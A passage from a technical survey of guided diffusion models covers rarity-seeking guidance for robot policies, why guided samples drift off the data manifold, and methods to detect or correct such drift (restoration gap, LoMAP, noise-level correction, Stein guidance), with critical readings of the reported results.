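1. Reduce the draft to a small number of key points, with the actions in between filled in by interpolation.
2. Generate many variations of the key points within a limited distance of the draft, and run each one in a simulator.
3. Keep the variations with the lowest cost, which combines failure at the task with departure from the draft.
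4. Move the search towards the best variations and repeat.

Once a variation is close to success, the cost also includes roughly the number of moments it has changed. A few large corrections then add less to the cost than small changes throughout the movement, so the repair keeps most of the unusual draft. If the repaired movement succeeds, Yu and colleagues add it to the training data. They then fine-tune the policy on the new movements, mixing in old demonstrations so that it keeps its earlier skills.

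The smallest test uses the agent mentioned at the start, whose 960 demonstrations contain only right turns, although left turns earn the same reward. Yu and colleagues skipped the repair step here and added the top fifth of the generated actions, ranked by reward, to the training data. The retrained policy developed a second peak at left turns. When the policy was instead fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, it kept turning right, because left turns earned no extra reward. The sampler did not use the reward, but the selection did, so the second peak resulted from both guidance towards rare actions and selection by reward.

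### How much the rarity guidance contributes

Yu and colleagues compared samplers on the percentile scale described at the start. The target band was the "frontier" between common and out-of-distribution chunks. Xie and colleagues' UmbrellaDiff was the closest published competitor.

| Sampler | Common | In the target band | Beyond the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 94% | 5% | 1% |
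| Best of 50 ordinary samples | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| UmbrellaDiff | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Random choice weighted towards the band | 74% | 23% | 4% |
| Method of Yu and colleagues | 41% | 59% | 0% |

Before scoring, the method ranks its candidates by the same percentile that defines the columns, putting those inside the band first and those beyond it last. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this ordering explains the zero in the last row, so the zero is not evidence that the potential keeps samples from going too far. Choosing among 50 ordinary samples already puts 55% in the band, so selection may also account for much of the 59%. They chose the band, and a different cut-off would change every number in the table.

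On eight simulated manipulation tasks, the original policy succeeded in 77.9% of attempts on average and the full method in 88.3%. Removing the repair step lowered the rate to 77.8%, so rare drafts alone brought no improvement. With repair but no rarity guidance, the rate was still 85.7%, which means that most of the gain comes from repair.

The case for the guidance has to depend on variety. One measure of variety is the extra density that successful attempts add in the rare tail of task features, such as where the gripper touches an object. It averaged 0.100 for the full method, 0.067 without the rarity guidance and 0.065 for the original policy. The full method's results varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.150 on this measure and 26 percentage points in success rate. Some of that spread reflects how hard each task is, but with only eight tasks, a difference of 0.03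 is weak evidence that the guidance increases variety.

The individual discoveries are more persuasive. Besides flipping the cube before grasping it, the robot grips a can in new ways and releases a tool in mid-air towards its hook. Yu and colleagues replayed selected movements from these three tasks on a real robot, showing that these movements work outside the simulator, at least in a carefully matched set-up.

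A second round of search gave mixed results. If it had only repeated the first, about 90% of its movements would have fallen between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the first round's. The figure was 94% for a task where two arms pass an object and 84% for hanging the tool, but only 0.5% for the can task, where the search found a new family of grips. Success on the can task rose from 94.7% to 99.8%. Yu and colleagues do not know whether, after many rounds, the search would stop finding new movements or start producing drafts that the repair step cannot fix. Both the potential and the repair step need careful tuning.

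### Is a rare sample new and valid?

All these methods assume that low density is a good guide to samples worth having. The argument is that people would already know about a solution if it were common in the data, so undiscovered solutions must be rare. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) applies this reasoning to drug design, hypothesizing that valuable molecules often lie in low-density regions, where guidance is also least reliable. But even if undiscovered solutions are all rare, they may make up only a tiny fraction of rare samples.

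An image's density often reflects how detailed it is rather than how novel it is. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that the images with the highest density are blurs and unnatural cartoons. On a set of face photographs, the log density had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) reports that among typical images, those with lower density have more detail, but extremely low density produces broken images. Guidance towards low density may therefore add texture and clutter instead of a new idea. This fits the bedrooms from minority guidance, whose unusual features were often additional objects. Conversely, a completely new kind of object photographed against a plain wall could have a fairly high density.

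What counts as rare also depends on who is measuring. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that earlier methods find images that are rare only in one model's training set. They take their measure from DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million varied pictures. For each image, they calculate

J(x) = Σ_i ln a_i(x),

where the a_i are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes to the image in different directions. Earlier work had found that J is higher where the encoder's training data are denser, so the guidance lowers it. To save time, they use only about the ten largest factors.

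Park and Um compared the 25 rarest images in CIFAR-10 under two measures. The rarest by distance to neighbouring images were scattered across the ten classes. The rarest by the encoder's density were 60% birds and 24% aeroplanes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. The second set is easier to interpret, but the two measures clearly differ on which images are rare. Park and Um describe the encoder's density as a stand-in for the real world, but it is more precisely the density of a very large picture collection, in which ostriches are rare partly because people seldom photograph them.

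Guidance towards low density can also produce invalid samples. In simulated mazes, Lee and Choi found that minority guidance produced both new routes and paths that no agent could follow. A simulator can tell these apart, which is why the robot experiments give the clearest evidence that this kind of search can work. But a movement that passes the simulator's test may not be new, because Yu and colleagues do not check whether it is still rare after repair. It may also be no better than the usual movement. In a task where the robot has to fit a part over a square peg, the typical rare behaviour was to miss, back off and try again. That may be a useful skill when something goes wrong, but it is a worse way to do the task than getting it right the first time.

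## How guided samples leave the data support, and how to detect it

Guidance towards low density can produce a new route through a maze, but it can also produce a path that goes through a wall. Strong guidance towards any reward carries the same risk. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) attributes such failures to the guidance term, to errors that build up over finite steps, and to low-density regions. Flaws in the reward also cause them, and training on preferences can build these failures into the model's weights.

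### The thin shell of noisy data

The network trains only on clean examples with Gaussian noise added. In high dimensions, these noisy examples occupy a thin region because the length of the noise varies little. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d entries has a length close to σ√d. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that for large d this length is approximately Gaussian with variance σ²/2, so its spread does not grow with the dimension. At σ = 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the length has a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 0.7.

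Noisy data therefore form a shell around the clean data. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) cites a version of this result for data that are spread evenly over a flat n-dimensional surface in D dimensions. In that case, the noisy points gather at a distance of σ√(D − n) from the surface.

If guidance pushes a noisy sample 5 units outwards along its own noise, the length of the noise grows from 100 to 105, about seven standard deviations above the mean. Random noise reaches that length about once in a trillion draws, so training almost certainly never included such a point at σ = 1. A push of the same size at right angles to the noise raises the length only to 100.1, although the sample may still look unusual along that one direction. Guidance with the reward −ln p pushes the sample outwards because it moves against the score, which at a typical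 noisy point points back along the noise.

### Whether later steps correct the error

With an exact score, the pull towards a flat manifold is proportional to the distance from it. In a deterministic sampler, that distance shrinks in proportion to σ, so a sample with 5% too much noise at σ = 1 still has 5% too much at σ = 0.1. The sample ends on the manifold because the excess shrinks to zero with the noise, but it stays seven standard deviations from the shell throughout sampling.

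A sampler that adds fresh noise corrects more of the error, because the new noise has the right length. The relative excess then falls in proportion to σ². In the example, it drops to 1.8 standard deviations when σ has halved, and to less than half a standard deviation when σ has halved again.

A trained network may not supply the exact score so far from its training data. Suppose that it always predicts noise of length 100σ, because the noise in all its training examples had about that length. As σ falls from 1 to zero, a deterministic sampler removes 100 units of noise and leaves the other 5. The excess grows from 5% of the usual length at σ = 1 to 10% at σ = 0.5 and 50% at σ = 0.1, so the network's input becomes less like its training data at every step. The finished sample keeps an error of about 0.05 in each entry, which would look like faint grain in an image. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion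 Guidance* describes the same kind of build-up under strong guidance, ending in visible texture or colour artefacts.

Guidance usually pushes at many steps, so a sample's distance from the manifold depends on the balance between this push and the score's pull back. An outward push of strength g cancels the exact score's pull at a distance of gσ² from the manifold. This distance shrinks to zero with the noise, so a push of limited strength cannot hold a sample off the manifold if the score is exact. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for curved manifolds and finds that guidance along or towards the manifold does not weaken the pull. However, this result holds only once the sample is close to the manifold, and guidance could prevent it from getting there.

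A guidance step tangent to the data manifold can also leave it, because the manifold curves. A step of length a along the tangent of a circle with radius ρ ends about a²/(2ρ) outside the circle, so doubling the step quadruples the error. In a toy example from *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026), the data lie along a spiral, and strong classifier-free guidance takes a straight shortcut that leaves it. *ManifoldGD* (2026) points out that near the end of sampling, when noise is low, even a small component off the manifold can sharply reduce the likelihood, and few steps remain to undo it.

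### Rewards that are too high outside the data

A learned reward is trained on a finite set of clean samples, so its values elsewhere are largely undetermined, as are the score's. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* cites evidence that noisy classifier gradients can push samples off the manifold, and adds that gradients tend to be less reliable where data are scarce.

A linear reward model shows how predicted rewards can be too high outside the training data. Let the predicted reward be the inner product of a weight vector with the sample, and let the training data lie in a 100-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional space. Each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of training examples to the weights, so the component of the weight vector orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value. If each weight starts with a variance of 1/10,000, this component has a length of about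 1. Moving a sample one unit in its direction therefore raises the predicted reward by about 1, although no training example supports the increase.

The starting weights could equally have given the opposite slope, and guidance would then have moved the sample the other way. A reward can therefore be right on average outside the data and still steer samples wrongly, because guidance always moves them towards places where the reward is overestimated. Exact guidance would largely avoid this, since the base density is close to zero off the manifold. Approximate guidance lacks this protection and also tends to overshoot within a mode.

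Guided images often leave the data support in their fine texture. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that reward models are extremely sensitive to high-frequency patterns that carry little meaning for people. In its example, a method optimises an image by following the gradient of PickScore, a model of human preferences. Over 30 steps, the score rises while unnatural noise spreads through the textured parts of the image. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar drift when a method optimises the whole denoising trajectory for reward.

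*MIRA* (2025) reports that optimising only the starting noise also produces oversaturated, high-contrast images with high rewards, even though the unmodified base model does all the denoising. Keeping the optimised noise close to ordinary noise does not solve the problem, because two nearby starting points can lead to very different distributions of images. The length of the noise is an especially weak check. For example, a vector of 10,000 ones has length 100, which puts it on the shell where random noise concentrates at σ = 1, but a random draw would almost never look like it.

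### Strong guidance with an exact score

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, prove that classifier-free guidance can distort samples even when the conditional and unconditional scores are exact and the labels are always correct. Their data are single numbers from two equally common classes. The positive class covers the interval from α₁ to α₂, and the negative class covers its mirror image, from −α₂ to −α₁. Guidance steers a deterministic sampler toward the positive class.

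Every point in the positive interval has probability 1 of belonging to the positive class. Raising that probability to a higher power has no effect, so exact tilting would give the same distribution at every guidance scale λ. The guided sampler instead concentrates its samples near the outer edge, α₂, and does so more tightly as λ grows.

The guided score is the conditional score plus (λ − 1) times the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. This difference is proportional to the probability, given the noisy sample, that the sample came from the wrong class. While the noise is high, the two classes overlap, so the added term is strong, and a large λ moves the sample far past the positive interval. There the wrong class is so improbable that the added term disappears, and the conditional score pulls the sample back. The sample reaches the interval's outer edge when hardly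 any noise remains, too late to move further in.

If each class is instead a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on +1 or −1, its support has no edge. For large λ, nearly all samples lie beyond √λ/4, so they move outwards without limit as λ increases.

Swinging past the data is risky with a learned score, because the sample passes through the far tail of the noisy data, where training barely constrains the network. Chidambaram and colleagues construct an example with data between 1 and 2 and between −2 and −1. Beyond a distant point, they replace both the conditional and the unconditional score with the score of a standard Gaussian. Guidance vanishes there because the two scores are equal, and the Gaussian score exactly cancels the rest of the sampler's motion. A sample that swings past the point therefore stops and never returns. The altered scores still have a tiny average error, because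 noisy data almost never reach that region.

The theorem shows that for any permitted score error, however small, there is some inaccurate score that sends strongly guided samples outside the data support with near certainty. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that strong enough guidance leads out of the support for any level of score error. Other errors of the same size could be harmless, for example if they strengthened the pull back towards the data.

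The guidance scales in the proofs are also far larger than practical ones. The conditions of the edge theorem require λ to exceed 10^4,000. In the example with the inaccurate score, the sample stops at ln(λ − 1)/32, which lies outside the data only if λ is above e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Chidambaram and colleagues say they did not try to find the smallest λ that works. A milder form of the effect appears at ordinary scales. Solving their equation numerically for the two Gaussian classes at λ = 4 gives a median sample of about 2.3, compared with 1.5 under exact tilting.

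### From the theorem to trained models

The experiments support the mechanism for simple data. When Chidambaram and colleagues guided samples towards one of two separate squares, larger guidance scales made trajectories swing out and back, and some failed to end in the square. They saw the same swing in a model of handwritten digits when they treated one digit as the positive class and the rest as the negative class. In both cases, the best-looking samples came from a guidance scale of λ = 4, the largest tested scale without a marked swing.

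On ImageNet, the swing did not appear even at λ = 25. Chidambaram and colleagues suspect this is because ImageNet's classes are not well separated. They instead used a simpler warning sign, pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 255. For tigers, λ = 5 was the largest tested scale with no invalid values, and it also gave the best pictures. For killer whales and porcupines, invalid values were already present at λ = 5, while for basketballs the error did not rise steadily with λ. A range check takes little compute and catches some failures, but it can miss an impossible object whose pixel values are all valid.

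The theory covers equally common classes, but a rare class should make the swing wider. In the earlier example with modes at −3 and 3, at σ = 3 and λ = 4, the extra push and the pull of the conditional score balance at about x = 4.1 if the modes are equally common. If the mode at 3 has a probability of 0.001, they balance at about x = 11, because the sample has to go much further before it is unlikely to have come from the common mode. Only about six in a million noisy training examples lie that far out, so strong classifier-free guidance towards a rare label relies on the network where it has had little training.

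### How preference training can cause the same drift

Guidance acts only during sampling, so lowering its scale removes the drift away from the data support. Fine-tuning on preferences changes the model's weights and can make the drift permanent. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and learn a velocity that carries noise to data. The models are fine-tuned on pairs of samples, with one sample in each pair labelled the winner and the other the loser.

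Direct preference optimisation, a standard method for language models, raises the probability of the winner in each preference pair relative to the loser. In theory, its target is a tilted version of the original model's distribution, which stays within that model's support. Probabilities take a lot of compute to calculate for flow models, so a variant called FlowDPO uses prediction errors instead. It trains the model to have lower error on winners and higher error on losers. The model can raise its error on a loser in many ways, and most of them move its predictions off the data manifold.

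Han and colleagues prove that a small training step takes a sample off the manifold if it moves that sample even slightly at right angles to the manifold. Almost any imperfect update would meet this condition, and the theorem gives no estimate of how far the sample moves, so the experiments are more informative.

In the first experiment, the data lie on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two preferred bumps and an unwanted dip between them. After 10,000 training steps, Han and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from each model and counted a sample as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value. The parameter β controls the preference loss, and the model changes less when β is large.

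| Training | In a preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, plus training on winners | 91.7% | 88.5% |

At β = 1, FlowDPO satisfies the preference in 92% of samples but puts none of them on the surface, a failure that can't be detected from the preference rate alone. Training only on winners satisfies the preference slightly more often and keeps most samples on the surface, so a high preference rate doesn't require this drift.

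The second experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image model, on pairs chosen for legible text. The table gives scores for correct text, prompt following (GenEval) and predicted human preference (HPSv3), where higher is better.

| Model | Guidance scale | Text | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 5.38 |
| Original | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| Winners only | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8.98 |
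| Winners only | 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 7.18 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |

On every measure, raising the guidance scale improves the original model but makes the FlowDPO model worse. Preference training has probably already moved samples close to the edge of the data support, so a scale that was safe before fine-tuning may push them outside it afterwards. The evidence for this drift is less direct than on the toy surface, because nobody knows where the manifold of real images lies.

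Han and colleagues observe that drift is easy to notice when the reward depends only on the text in an image, because the rest of the image visibly deteriorates. A reward that scores the whole image can rise along with the drift and hide it. They expect the problem to be more dangerous in robotics, where leaving the manifold means unexpected movements, but they tested only images. They also used a fixed set of preference pairs, so the results do not cover methods that collect new preferences during training.

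### Why likelihood is a poor test

Rejecting samples with low density under the base model is a poor way to catch off-manifold samples in high dimensions, even though such samples should have low density. The log density of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian values has a standard deviation of about 71. Changing one value to 7, which would practically never occur, lowers the log density by only about 24, well within normal variation. A plan that crosses a wall at one moment contains this kind of error, since a few of its numbers are impossible and the rest are ordinary.

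High density does not guarantee validity either. In the same example, a sample of 10,000 zeros has a log density 5,000 above the average, although no real sample looks like that. A test that also rejects unusually high densities would reject the zeros but accept a sample of 10,000 ones, whose log density is exactly average. Density tests can also miss real rare events, such as the Antarctic heatwave that a climate model gave an ordinary density.

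For a trained model, the calculated density also depends on the learned score, so it is least reliable for samples outside the data support, which are the ones the test is supposed to find.

### The restoration gap

A different test measures whether the model can restore a sample after noise has damaged it. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, add noise to a finished plan, run the reverse process to remove it, and measure how far the result lies from the original. The restoration gap is the average distance over many draws of the noise:

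gap(x₀) = E‖x₀ − restore(x₀ + σz)‖.

The planner has learned to join familiar pieces of movement, so when it restores a feasible plan, the result should be close to the original. If a plan passes through a wall, the reverse process tends to replace it with a route around the wall, which leaves a large gap between the original and restored plans.

Lee and colleagues tested this on plans that Diffuser generated for a large maze, and labelled a plan an artefact if it passed through a wall. Artefacts had larger gaps than normal plans, and the gap separated the two groups more clearly than either of two scores based on distances to real data, or a discriminator trained to tell real plans from generated ones. The discriminator tended to respond to individual moves and miss a plan's overall structure. Plans with the largest gaps also performed worst when the agent followed them.

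Guidance that lowered the gap also improved plans the most, raising the average score in the maze from 123.5 to 135.4, compared with 126.9 to 128.9 for the alternatives. In a block-stacking task, plans with large gaps had the robot arm jump to a new position or take a block from beneath others. However, only the maze task has explicit labels for artefacts, and Lee and colleagues leave a similar analysis of harder tasks to future work.

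They also bound the test's error rates, under a strong assumption. Let d be the number of entries in a plan. The length of the score must be at most C for every normal plan and at least C + Δ for every artefact. The two noise terms, from damaging the plan and from restoring it, can blur this difference, so Δ has to be large enough to outweigh them:

Δ ≥ (2√d + 2√(d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ))) / σ.

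A suitable threshold then keeps both the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed artefacts below 2δ. The proof sets the threshold at

b = σ(Cσ + √d + √(d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ))).

The proposition also allows any higher value, but raising the threshold too far would miss artefacts.

For d = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be at least 131. The score at a typical noisy point is about √d/σ ≈ 32 long. If C is also about 32, every artefact's score must be about five times as long as a normal plan's. The bound therefore applies only when the model already separates the two groups by a wide margin, and it gives no guarantee for artefacts that are only slightly wrong.

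A detector can also stop working when guidance optimises it. To save time, Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict the gap and steered plans towards low predictions. Without extra regularisation, performance fell as the planning budget grew, because the sampler found plans whose gap the network underestimated. Guidance does not push samples towards a test's errors if the test is used only to check finished samples.

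### Rare and valid samples can fail the test

The restoration gap is almost the same as the minority score that Um, Lee and Ye use to find rare images, but it uses the full reverse process instead of a single denoising step. Lee and colleagues lower the restoration gap to avoid artefacts, whereas image researchers raise this kind of error to find unusual samples.

We can quantify the conflict in the two-mode example by treating a sample at 0, in the empty space between the modes, as an artefact and restoring each sample with an exact score.

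| Sample | Gap after noise of σ = 1 | Gap after noise of σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Common, at −3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rare and valid, at 3 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Artefact, at 0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The test ranks the samples correctly with moderate noise, but with strong noise the reverse process sends nearly everything to the common mode, and the valid rare sample scores twice as badly as the artefact. Strong noise does improve the error bound by allowing a smaller Δ, and Lee and colleagues got their best results at 90% of the maximum noise time. Keeping rare behaviours requires less noise, but in the maze experiments the gap was less closely related to a plan's performance at lower noise.

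Distance to the nearest training example has a similar weakness. It can show that a sample is not a copy, but it measures how large a change is, not whether the change is possible. In a plan with 100 positions, moving one position of a recorded path half a metre into a wall gives a distance of 0.5 from the data, while a valid new route that runs one metre to the side throughout has a distance of 10. Any cut-off that accepts the new route also accepts the path into the wall. Measuring distances between learned features can help, but only if those features encode the wall.

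### Simulators, physical trials and the choice of threshold

A collision check in a maze depends only on where the walls are, so a path's familiarity doesn't affect the result. A simulator also checks forces, contact and timing, so it can determine whether a movement obeys the rules it models. However, it may leave out friction or allow an impossible grasp, and a long enough search may find such faults. The final test is then a physical trial, such as the replays of selected movements on a real robot. In driving, even a physically possible movement may be one that no driver would make, which a physics simulator cannot detect. Image models usually have no simulator, so people have to inspect the results.

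Using a stricter threshold in a data-based test does not remove the need for these checks. Suppose that 1,000 guided samples include 200 artefacts and 10 new, valid behaviours, and that the test gives both groups the same distribution of scores. On average, a threshold that rejects 95% of the artefacts leaves 10 artefacts and 0.5 new behaviours, while one that rejects half leaves 100 artefacts and 5 new behaviours. The ratio is 20 to 1 either way, and rejecting every artefact would also reject every new behaviour. Real tests may separate the two groups better, but the overlap is likely to be worst for the most novel behaviours.

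The same test is more useful for deciding what to simulate. If it reliably recognises the 790 ordinary samples, only the other 210 need to be simulated, and all ten discoveries are kept. Yu and colleagues make a similar compromise by favouring a band of moderately rare movements, which reduces the effort spent on hopeless drafts but may miss valid movements beyond the band. A strict threshold makes more sense when a robot is about to carry out a plan, because a missed artefact can cause damage, while rejecting a valid new plan usually only means trying again.

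## Methods that keep guided samples near the data

Checking finished samples can reject artefacts, but only after the sampler has used computing time to generate them. Several methods act earlier, either by moving the guided sample back towards the data after each step or by changing only the noise that the reverse process starts from. Any method that keeps samples near the data may also pull a rare behaviour back to the common one, so a low artefact count is not enough to recommend a method for finding rare behaviour.

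### Projection onto similar training plans

Lee and Choi use the training set itself as the reference. Their method, local manifold approximation and projection (LoMAP), needs no extra training. After each guided step of a planner such as Diffuser, it does the following:

1. Compute the denoised estimate of the current noisy plan.
2. Find the k clean training plans most similar to that estimate, judged by the angle between them as vectors.
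3. Add noise to these neighbours, up to the current noise level.
4. Fit a low-dimensional plane to the noisy neighbours using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. Keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variation.
5. Replace the guided plan with its projection onto the plane.

The plane approximates the data manifold around the current plan. Projecting the guidance update onto this plane removes the part along directions in which similar training plans do not vary.

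Lee and Choi gave the planner only a start and a goal in two simulated mazes. They counted a start–goal pair as a failure if any of its sampled plans crossed a wall, so the test gets stricter as more plans are sampled. LoMAP had the fewest failures in both mazes. Guidance that lowers the restoration gap also removed many bad plans, but the remaining plans followed fewer routes, while LoMAP's stayed spread out. LoMAP raised the average score with a fixed goal from 123.0 to 151.9 in the largest maze. In the medium maze, it was no better than earlier ways of refining plans.

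The gain was largest in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. Planning the whole walk at once mostly fails there, so a hierarchical planner generates a series of subgoals, then plans the short movements between them. A subgoal on the wrong side of a wall ruins the movements that follow. Applying LoMAP to the subgoals raised the average score from 55.3 to 86.7, with improvements in all four versions of the task. Without the hierarchy, LoMAP raised the average from 13.3 to only 34.2, so it is not a substitute for dividing the walk into subgoals.

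Lee and Choi also combined LoMAP with minority guidance, which on its own had produced both new and impossible routes through a maze. Projection repaired the impossible routes and kept a shortcut that plain Diffuser had missed. Lee and Choi show this only in pictures and don't count how many new routes survived. Projection could keep the shortcut only if some training plans already ran close to it, so the test covers behaviour that is rare in the training data, not behaviour that is absent from it.

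LoMAP can destroy a valid plan that is unlike any in the training data. Diffuser, trained only on straight paths, could join pieces of them into a V, say with height |t| at times t from −1 to 1. Near the end of sampling, when little noise is left, the plane through neighbouring training plans contains only straight paths. Projection would therefore replace the V with the closest straight path, a flat line at height ½, and erase the turn. The conflict arises because Diffuser composes new plans by checking only neighbouring moments, whereas LoMAP compares whole plans. Dividing the task into short segments reduces this conflict, because a short segment is more likely to resemble one in the training data.

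The same problem occurs in a milder form when a rare route has only a few recorded examples. If k exceeds the number of examples, the remaining neighbours come from other routes and tilt the plane towards those routes. A smaller k would help with the rare route but would approximate the manifold more crudely elsewhere.

Taken literally, the published projection step would also move a plan off the thin shell where noisy data lies. It projects the plan onto a plane through k noisy neighbours. This plane has at most k dimensions, and the plan's own noise is independent of the neighbours' noise, so the projection would remove most of the plan's noise along with the unwanted push. With 1,000 entries and 20 neighbours, the noise would lose about 86% of its length. The good scores suggest that either the planner works despite this loss or the implementation avoids it.

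### Correcting the noise level

*Temporal Alignment Guidance* works with the shell directly, training a small network, the time predictor, to predict which noise level a noisy example came from. During sampling, the method adds the gradient of the log-probability of the correct noise level, multiplied by a strength ω, just as classifier guidance does with a label.

If all noise levels are equally likely beforehand, the probability of level σ for a sample x is p_σ(x) divided by the sum of the densities at all levels. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the push:

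∇log p_σ(x) − Σ P(σ′ | x) ∇log p_σ′(x),

where the sum runs over every noise level σ′. The sample moves towards places where data are dense at the correct level and away from places where they are dense at the others. Take the earlier example of a noise vector with 10,000 entries and length 105 at σ = 1. It looks like ordinary noise from σ = 1.05. If the data were a single point, the correction at ω = 1 would add about 9% to the inward pull of the score.

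One test steered an image model trained on CIFAR-10 towards chosen classes using diffusion posterior sampling, which applies the reward to the denoised estimate. The table shows the results at increasing guidance strengths. Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class.

| Guidance strength | FID without correction | FID with correction | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
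|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 217.1 | 190.4 | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 269.5 | 231.9 | 51.4% | 62.3% |
| 2.5 | 334.1 | 289.7 | 41.9% | 51.9% |
| 5.0 | 384.8 | 347.8 | 29.4% | 41.0% |

The correction improves both measures at every strength, but it undoes only part of the damage. Uncorrected guidance at strength 1.5 has almost the same accuracy as corrected guidance at 2.5, and a better FID. Where the task allows it, reducing the guidance strength is easier than applying the correction.

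The correction had a larger effect on molecules. When the guidance targeted polarizability, the correction raised the stability score from 28.4% to 96.4% and reduced the error in polarizability by 40%. On ImageNet, it lowered the FID slightly, from 196.9 to 192.2, but also lowered accuracy from 24.5% to 22.9%. The experimenters searched for the best correction strength for each target, so some of the gains reflect tuning.

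The same predictor gives a measure of drift, the Time-Gap, which is the average number of steps between the predicted noise level and the correct one. The Time-Gap tracks image quality only roughly. In a test that added extra noise at every step, raising ω from 1 to 2 reduced the Time-Gap from 41.8 to 39.0 but worsened the FID from 120.9 to 132.6.

The amount of noise is a poor indicator of whether a plan is possible. Suppose again that a path has 100 positions in a plane, one of which lies half a metre inside a wall. With noise of one metre per coordinate, the misplaced position lengthens the apparent noise by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, which even an exact predictor could not detect. The excess grows to an easily detectable 4.5 standard deviations when the noise falls to five centimetres, but by then the sampler can hardly change the route.

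Rare valid samples can also look misplaced. In the two-mode example, a sample at the centre of the rare mode at σ = 0.3 is about 28 times as probable at σ = 3, where noise often carries common samples as far as the rare mode. An exact predictor would therefore mistake it for a common sample with more noise. The resulting push does little harm, since it points away from the common mode and the rare mode's own score holds the sample in place. If the sample had thousands of entries, the predictor could also infer the true noise level from the others. The method thus seems less likely than projection to erase a rare behaviour, but none of its published tests measures this.

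### Correcting the denoised estimate

Reward models give unreliable values when the denoised estimate resembles no real sample. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* therefore moves the estimate to a more plausible place before applying the reward. It works on a batch of samples and needs the score of the clean samples that could have produced each noisy one. At the denoised estimate m, Bayes' rule gives this score as

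∇log p(m) + (x_t − m)/σ².

By Tweedie's formula, the second term is −∇log p_σ(x_t), so the existing network can compute both terms. Each estimate then moves along a weighted average of these scores over the batch, in which similar estimates have the most weight. A repulsive term stops the estimates from collapsing onto one another. This procedure, Stein variational gradient descent, follows the direction that reduces the KL divergence from the true distribution fastest. Finally, the method adds noise to return the estimates to the current noise level and pushes them towards higher reward and, by moving against the score, towards lower density.

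The main experiment searched for small molecules that might bind to a given protein. A molecule counted as a hit only if it had low similarity to every training molecule, was easy to synthesize, resembled known drugs, and had a better docking score than the median for compounds known to be active. The docking score is a computed estimate of binding, and no laboratory test confirmed the hits. The table gives the percentage of hits for four proteins.

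| Method | Fa7 | 5ht1b | Jak2 | Parp1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 0.37 | 4.67 | 1.17 | 1.93 |
| Guidance by a classifier trained on noisy molecules | 0.73 | 18.67 | 9.20 | 7.02 |
| Stein guidance without the correction | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Stein guidance without the low-density push | 0.92 | 21.28 | 8.31 | 8.30 |
| Full Stein guidance | 1.16 | 22.69 | 9.17 | 8.78 |

Without the correction, guidance did worse than no guidance on every protein. The predicted rewards looked good, but the molecules became hard to make and unlike drugs. With the correction, guidance beat the trained classifier on three proteins and roughly tied with it on Jak2. The push towards low density added between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points, which only modestly supports the idea that the best molecules lie in sparse regions.

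A simpler correction that moves each sample independently of the rest of the batch reached 21.7% on 5ht1b and 8.7% on Jak2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having some correction, not from the Stein procedure in particular. Larger batches did not help consistently. The correction added 85% to the running time for molecules and 36% for images. It also raised accuracy on an image-labelling task from 48.2% to 54.0% but worsened the FID from 89.5 to 105.4, so better guidance did not always make samples more realistic.

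Because of the similarity condition, this is the best evidence among these correction methods that samples can stay realistic without returning to known examples. The method can accept a new molecule because it relies on the learned score, whereas LoMAP relies on stored neighbours. But the correction does not favour rare samples. It moves estimates towards what the base model would produce from the current noisy sample, and at the midpoint of the two-mode example at σ = 3, that is the common mode 99.9% of the time. Reaching the rare mode therefore depends entirely on the reward and the low-density push.

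### Learning which noise to start from

A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into one fixed output, so choosing the noise can steer the result without changing the sampling steps. As long as the chosen noise looks like ordinary noise, the network receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the base model could have produced the same output without steering.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a learning problem for robots. In their method, DSRL, a small network looks up a starting noise for each situation, the frozen robot policy converts that noise into an action chunk, and a reward indicates whether the task succeeded. Learning uses two value estimates:

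1. One network learns the value of real actions from recorded attempts.
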